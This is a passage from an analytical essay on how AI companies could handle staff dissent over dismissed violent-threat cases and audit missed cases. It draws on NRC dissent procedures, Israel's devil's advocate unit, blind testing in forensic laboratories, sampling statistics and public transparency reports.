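6. An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The goal for an appeal is another 77 business days.

If the agency meets every goal, a case that goes to appeal takes more than 42 weeks. Officials can act sooner if a filing seems to point to an immediate danger to the public, but they have often taken longer. In 2000, an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, found that some cases had gone on for years. Harrison (2018) checked the agency's tracking data for an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, and confirmed that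 cases were slow.

Staff seldom use the program. NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004, or two to three a year, and 24 decisions. The agency does not seem to publish how often a filing changes a decision. Harrison's review found that the tracking systems had no data on complaints unrelated to slowness, such as doubts about reviewers' objectivity. Senior managers widely agreed that they would keep the program even if it never changed anything, because they valued giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response.

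A success rate would also be hard to define, because a panel can accept an objection without reversing the decision. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) answers a dissenter point by point. It upholds one objection because the panel itself "could not understand the rationale" for the staff's conclusion. Such a reply shows even a losing dissenter which of her arguments failed.

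A dissenter may also persuade reviewers on many points without changing the decision. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator, but the owner got permission for 21 days and then 62. Some NRC staff filed formal objections. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017), a critical account for the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the panel agreed with many of their points but the approval stood. The program's current goal for handling an objection is 135 business days, about three times as long as the 62 calendar days in dispute.

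### What happened to the dissenters

The NRC's policy forbids reprisals, but staff have long doubted it. The 2000 audit found a strong belief among staff that filing would harm their careers. In 2014 only 15 percent of employees said they would be unwilling to use the program, which the agency found encouraging, but most of those employees had never filed anything.

People who had filed were much less positive. The agency later studied reprisals, drawing on a 2016 survey of staff who had used the program. Every respondent reported a negative consequence, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*. Utility Dive reports that they all felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement.

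There are two or three filings a year, so "everyone" could mean fewer than ten people, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measured respondents' perceptions, and a manager may have had other reasons for not promoting them. In Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), an NRC spokesman pointed out that the head of the agency's risk analysis division had once filed a formal objection himself. Still, a potential dissenter who asks around will hear these stories, whether or not her colleagues are right about the cause.

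The program offers some confidentiality, since a manager can file on an employee's behalf without naming her. It does not accept anonymous filings.

Harrison also found that people who filed mostly wanted the process to work better, while the officials who decided cases mostly wanted it to take less effort. His review proposed giving simple cases a smaller panel, or none. The pressure for speed has continued, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends faster decisions and more ways to settle disagreements without escalation. A quick settlement suits everyone if the dissenter is satisfied, but it can also be a way to politely pressure her into giving up.

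### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. Israeli military intelligence had seen their armies gather but believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better weapons for striking deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. After the war, the intelligence directorate set up a small unit to argue against the directorate's assessments. Israelis often call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is more likely".

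The unit has advantages that most devil's advocates lack. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in 2007 that experienced officers staff it and that its papers go straight to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers. It can also examine possibilities that nobody else considers likely, but it can't make anyone act on its conclusions.

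In July 2023, an Israeli intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched a detailed Hamas plan, already in Israeli hands, for an attack from Gaza. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, according to *The New York Times*. The analyst was a sincere dissenter with new evidence. Israeli media have reported that the head of the devil's advocate unit also warned, in the weeks before the October 7 attack, that the accepted view of Hamas could be wrong. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in the attack.

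The Israeli army's investigations, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had assumed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war, and had treated its attack plan as unrealistic. According to press summaries, the investigations also found that commanders had not seriously discussed what would happen if they were wrong. The army had a unit whose job was to raise that question. Much less is public about who read the unit's warnings and what they replied.

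A unit whose job is to disagree will have been wrong many times, and its readers get used to that, so it isn't clear that the commanders should have listened. Nobody has published a count of the unit's earlier warnings and how many came true. American agencies also use devil's advocacy, but RAND, a research institute, noted in 2016 that they had made little effort to find out whether such techniques improve their analysis.

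### When a manager still says no

Sincere, well-informed dissent can reach the right person and still change nothing. At OpenAI, staff had already argued openly for telling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, so a devil's advocate would have added little. A review team in this position needs rules for what happens after a manager hears an objection and rejects it.

Suppose reviewers send managers 100 cases a month, managers refuse 90 of them, and reviewers strongly disagree with six of the refusals. The time estimates below are guesses, but they give an idea of the costs:

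| Rule | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The manager replies to each objection in writing | A reason that the reviewer can challenge and an auditor can check | About 2 hours a month, at 20 minutes a reply |
| The manager has to reply by a deadline | The case can't wait until it is too late | Hurried replies, and staff on duty at weekends |
| Somebody outside the manager's team decides | A judge who isn't defending an earlier decision | About 3 hours a month, at 30 minutes a case |
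| One reviewer can send the case up alone | A second decision that the manager can't block | Up to 45 hours a month if reviewers contest every refusal |

A written reply takes little time, and it makes the manager say whether he thinks the user is harmless or thinks the risk is too low to justify a call, but he could paste in the same sentence every time. The US Food and Drug Administration, one of the organizations in Harrison's review, asks decision-makers for a written explanation when they go against a recommendation. This rule is better than asking for a reply only when somebody complains, because the reviewer doesn't have to start a dispute to get an explanation.

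The most important part of a deadline is what happens when the manager misses it. He can win by doing nothing if the case stays closed, but he loses control of the decision if the case goes automatically to the next decision-maker. The months the NRC takes might suit an argument about reactor design, but a review team probably needs an answer within hours when the user might act that night, and within a day or two otherwise.

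An outside decision-maker and a right to escalate work much better together. If reviewers have no right to escalate, the outsider sees only the cases that managers choose to show her. Reviewers need the outsider because their appeals may otherwise go to the executive who told the manager to refuse. At a small company, everyone senior enough to overrule a manager may already have taken part in the decision. The company could then contract a retired police officer or a forensic psychologist to hear the appeal, who would need access to the full conversation and the authority to order a referral.

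Reviewers who have the right to escalate should normally take a case to someone else at the company, where a false alarm does little harm, rather than to the police. They could still overuse this right, but a monthly limit would be a poor solution. A reviewer with two appeals left would save them for cases she was sure about, and ambiguous cases most need another opinion. Showing each reviewer how often the outside decision-maker agreed with her, and why, would work better. A low rate of agreement shouldn't count against her, since even one success in fifty may be worth the time.

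The bigger danger is that nobody uses the channel. Going over a manager's head is unpleasant even where the rules allow it, and the NRC's experience suggests that a promise of protection does not remove the worry. The company could make escalation automatic. Each reviewer would record her estimate of the risk before she knew the manager's view. If the estimate was above the threshold and the manager closed the case anyway, the software would send the case up, so she would not have to decide whether to defy him. He might still press her to lower her estimates next time, so an auditor should check whether reviewers' estimates fall after a manager has lost a few appeals.

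## Finding out how many cases were missed

A count of police referrals can't show how many cases a company missed, because the missed cases are among those reviewers dismissed, and reviewers hardly ever learn what a dismissed user went on to do. Even forensic examiners, who work with evidence for a living, are vague about their errors. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* reports that 79 percent of the 183 examiners surveyed could not name a source for their estimates of error rates.

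A company can look for missed cases by rereading a sample of dismissals, by planting test cases, or by starting from a violent act and searching for earlier flags.

### Rereading a sample of dismissals

Suppose reviewers dismiss 50,000 cases in a quarter. The company picks 500 of them at random and has experienced auditors read them without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The auditors conclude that two should have been escalated. That is 0.4 percent, so the best estimate is that the team missed 200 of the 50,000.

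Because the sample contained only two misses, this estimate depends heavily on chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 24 to 722 missed cases. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true number in about 95 of 100 such audits. The company now knows that it misses cases, but not whether it misses a few dozen or several hundred.

Finding no misses in the sample wouldn't mean there were none. If the team had missed 300 cases, or 0.6 percent, the chance that a random sample of 500 contained none of them would be 0.994 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 5 percent. So up to about 300 could remain. In general, if auditors read *n* of *N* dismissals and find no misses, the upper limit is about:

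3 × *N* / *n*

To bring the limit down to 50, they would have to read 3,000 cases.

If auditors know that the sample contains only dismissals, they also know the first verdict on every case. The company should therefore mix in perhaps 100 cases that reviewers escalated, which would also show whether the auditors recognize serious cases.

When misses are this rare, the auditors' own mistakes can greatly distort the estimate. If they wrongly object to 2 percent of the 498 correct dismissals, they add about ten false misses to the two real ones, and the estimate rises from 200 missed cases to 1,200. Several people should separately read every case an auditor wants to overturn, which in this example means only a dozen conversations.

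Most users in these 200 cases would still be harmless, because the threshold for an internal escalation is low. In the earlier example, three of about 9,800 dismissed users were real threats. At that rate, 50,000 dismissals would include about 15, and a sample of 500 would have an 86 percent chance of including none. An audit can show whether reviewers follow the company's standard, but it would take a very long time to show whether the standard is right.

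### Reading more of the borderline cases

Auditors learn more from the same amount of reading if they concentrate on cases near the threshold. The company can identify these from the software's scores or from the risk estimates that reviewers recorded. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 dismissals were borderline and contain 180 of the 200 missed cases:

| Which 500 cases the auditors read | Missed cases they find, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 200 |
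|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 2 | about 141 |
| 250 borderline cases and 250 others | 9 | about 84 |

The auditors read one in 20 of the borderline cases, so each miss they find there stands for 20. Each miss they find among the other cases stands for 180. A purely random sample would need about 1,400 cases to be equally accurate. Nine examples also give the company a much better idea of what its reviewers overlook.

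The auditors still have to read some of the other 45,000, because the scores may be wrong about the same users the reviewers misjudged. If they find no misses among 250 of these, up to 540 could remain. That is weak reassurance, but it improves as audits accumulate. After four quarters with no misses among 1,000 such cases, the limit would be about 135 a quarter, provided the team's performance had stayed the same.

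Auditors should also review cases within days of their dismissal. An audit six months later would estimate the number of missed cases just as well, but a warning about a dangerous user might come too late to be useful.

### Fake cases in a Houston crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which tests evidence mainly for the city's police, has planted fake cases among its real ones since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff in a separate quality division invent a suspect, buy blood with a known alcohol content, and submit it through the police property room like any other sample. They aim to make planted cases 5 percent of each section's caseload. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 planted cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognized 51 as fakes.

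Analysts could spot some fakes because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One examiner correctly identified a fake because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never examined it before. Analysts who spot a fake get a Starbucks gift card, and those who call a real case fake pay a dollar. The laboratory was still planting 13 toxicology cases a month at the end of 2025, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026).

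It is worth the trouble to keep reviewers from knowing which cases are tests. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, both false positives and false negatives, on samples they didn't know were tests. A review team that does well on its annual training quiz may do worse in its routine work.

A perfect record also depends on what counts as a mistake. In Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), *Blind testing in firearms*, examiners never matched a bullet or cartridge case to the wrong gun or ruled out the right one. But they called 40.3 percent of the comparisons inconclusive when the true answer was a match or a non-match. The laboratory deliberately included difficult and damaged items, so many of those answers were reasonable, and the percentage may not apply to ordinary casework. A review team has its own versions of "inconclusive", such as marking a user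 as low priority. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that tests should score every answer, including inconclusive ones. The company should count "low priority" as a miss if a planted user needed escalating.

The fingerprint results are more worrying. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) covers 376 planted prints. Examiners made no false matches, but for 41 percent of the prints they found no match even though the right person was in the database. The search software caused most of these misses, since examiners overlooked the right person only twice when the software returned him. An AI company can likewise test its software as well as its reviewers by typing test conversations into the chatbot rather than adding them to the review queue.

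Fingerprint examiners, like AI companies, seem to fear a false accusation more than a miss. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* summarizes a palm-print study in which 226 examiners wrongly matched two pairs of prints and wrongly excluded 552. Their error rates were 0.7 percent for prints from different people and 9.5 percent for prints from the same person.

### Planting a dangerous user

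Fake chat users are in one respect easier to plant than fake forensic evidence, because reviewers at an AI company already have no contact with the user. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a laboratory needs case managers to separate its analysts from the people requesting tests before it can test blind. But a convincing fake user needs weeks of dull conversation about homework or car repairs. If the test writer goes straight to the threat, reviewers will be able to tell that the user is fake.

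Most planted cases should be harmless. If the company copied Houston's 5 percent target using only planted threats, the 10,000 accounts in the earlier example would include 500 fake threats and ten real ones, and reviewers would come to expect danger far too often. Harmless cases would also let the company measure false alarms. A hundred planted threats spread over a year, about two a week, would be enough for a rough measurement. If reviewers escalated 70 of them, their true catch rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 60 and 79 percent. The rate for real threats could be quite different, because they may be harder or easier to recognize than the invented ones.

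The test should continue past the first reviewer to the managers and lawyers, who also shouldn't know the user is fake. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege that safety staff recommended calling the police and that executives refused. OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved, and nobody has yet proved who made the decision. If the plaintiffs are right, a test that ended with the reviewers would have found nothing wrong.

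Someone has to stop a test case's referral before it reaches the police. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the Houston laboratory accidentally uploaded two of its test DNA profiles to CODIS, the system American laboratories use to share profiles. An AI company that accidentally referred a test case to the police could send armed officers to look for a fictional person, possibly at a real family's address.

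### Working backward from an attack

In England, a panel reviews the death of every child and considers what doctors, social workers and others knew beforehand. An AI company could do the same when one of its users attacks somebody. It would search for the person's accounts, list any flags on them and find the step where the case stopped. Unlike an audit of dismissals, this can uncover dangerous users the software never flagged.

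OpenAI could look for missed cases among the users identified in government requests, without waiting for a famous case. For each user, it could check whether it had flagged that person and what its reviewers had decided. The company received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 75 and 10 for the previous six months. Many of the requests presumably concern fraud and other crimes unrelated to violence, but checking all 174 from the first half of 2026 would take little work.

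Parents could also supply information. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The company could ask these parents for context, since they may know about a threat at school or a short story the teenager was writing for class.

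Working backward is prone to hindsight bias. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anesthesiologists judged the same medical care more harshly when they read that the patient had suffered permanent rather than temporary harm. A reviewer who knows that a user killed someone will likewise judge his old messages more harshly.

The review also starts with the one user who attacked and leaves out everyone who wrote similar things but did not attack anyone. If 400 users had sent equally alarming messages and only he became violent, the risk was one in 400, or 0.25 percent. If the threshold for referral was 1 percent, the reviewer was right not to call the police about him.

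A company can reduce both problems by removing everything written after the dismissal from the old conversation and mixing what remains with 19 similar conversations that reviewers dismissed in the same month. It then asks people who don't know the case which of the 20 they would escalate. If they pick only the attacker's, the first reviewer probably missed something visible. If they pick 12, the team is probably dismissing many cases that it should escalate, and the attacker's happened to be the one that became known. This wouldn't work for Tumbler Ridge, because everybody in the field would recognize the conversation.

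### What a public report would need

Outsiders could judge a review team much better if the company published these figures every six months:

| Figure | What readers could learn |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, and accounts a person reviewed | Whether staff keep up with the software |
| Escalations inside the company | How many cases drop out between first review and the police |
| Referrals, by country and type of threat | Whether a change reflects new users, new rules or new places |
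| Dismissals audited and overturned | Roughly how many cases the team missed, with a margin of error |
| Time from flag to decision, including the slowest cases | Whether urgent cases wait over a weekend |
| How often two reviewers disagree | Whether the criteria are clear enough to apply consistently |
| Police feedback on referrals | How many people posed no serious danger |

The company should count people as well as reports. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* notes that several reports can concern the same user and that its total includes supplementary reports. Police feedback will be incomplete, because officers who visit someone and find nothing can't be certain that the person was harmless. The company should therefore record "no further action" and "no danger found" as separate categories.

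A company could reduce the number of overturned dismissals by choosing lenient auditors, so an outside body should draw the sample and reread part of it. Companies would also need to use similar standards for their results to be comparable. After the shooting, British Columbia's premier called for a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting, according to Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

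OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, and include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data". OpenAI has promised "meaningful findings", which Rijo notes leaves the company to decide what is meaningful. OpenAI also says the report will cover how effective its safeguards are, which it can't show without some measurement of the cases it dismissed. One anonymized example of a dismissal that an auditor overturned would be more informative than several examples of successful referrals.

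OpenAI's transparency page includes counts of government requests and child safety reports, but not of referrals over violence. Anthropic publishes the number of appeals it receives and upholds, which helps outsiders judge how often it bans people wrongly. No AI company appears to publish a comparable figure for cases that reviewers wrongly dismissed.

Companies have a legal reason to avoid estimating how many cases they missed. 정 (2026), in the Korean law column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, points out that a company that looks for dangerous users may carry more responsibility than one that never looked. An audit that estimated 200 missed cases would be very useful to anyone suing the company. 정 recommends that companies record the grounds for each decision and who approved it, in a form nobody can alter later. Legislators could encourage audits by keeping the results out of lawsuits while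 leaving victims free to obtain those original records. Victims would lose some evidence, but without that protection the company might never do the audit.

### Reading more private conversations

An audit of 500 dismissals means that another stranger reads the private messages of 500 people. Nearly all of these people are harmless, and OpenAI told the Canadian government that it also has to protect the "vast majority" who use its products responsibly. Still, a reviewer has already read every dismissed conversation, and the audit adds a second reader for only one in 100. Reading random conversations that the software never flagged would be a much greater intrusion and would find far fewer threats. Planted cases are better for testing the software because they expose nobody's messages.

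OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. The same rules should apply to auditors. Removing names and addresses would help protect privacy, although a detail such as a former girlfriend's name or the address of her gym may make a threat credible. Auditors could start with a redacted version and ask for the missing details when they matter.

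Working backward from attacks is worse for privacy than auditing, because the company has to keep dismissed conversations for longer. An auditor who works promptly needs them for a few weeks, but the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban. If a company kept every dismissed conversation for a year, it would have an archive of what people wrote at their angriest, which hackers could steal and police could demand. It could instead keep the flagged passages and the reviewer's reasons for a year and delete the rest. Investigators would have less context for judging an old decision, but they could still see what the reviewer had noticed and why she closed the case.
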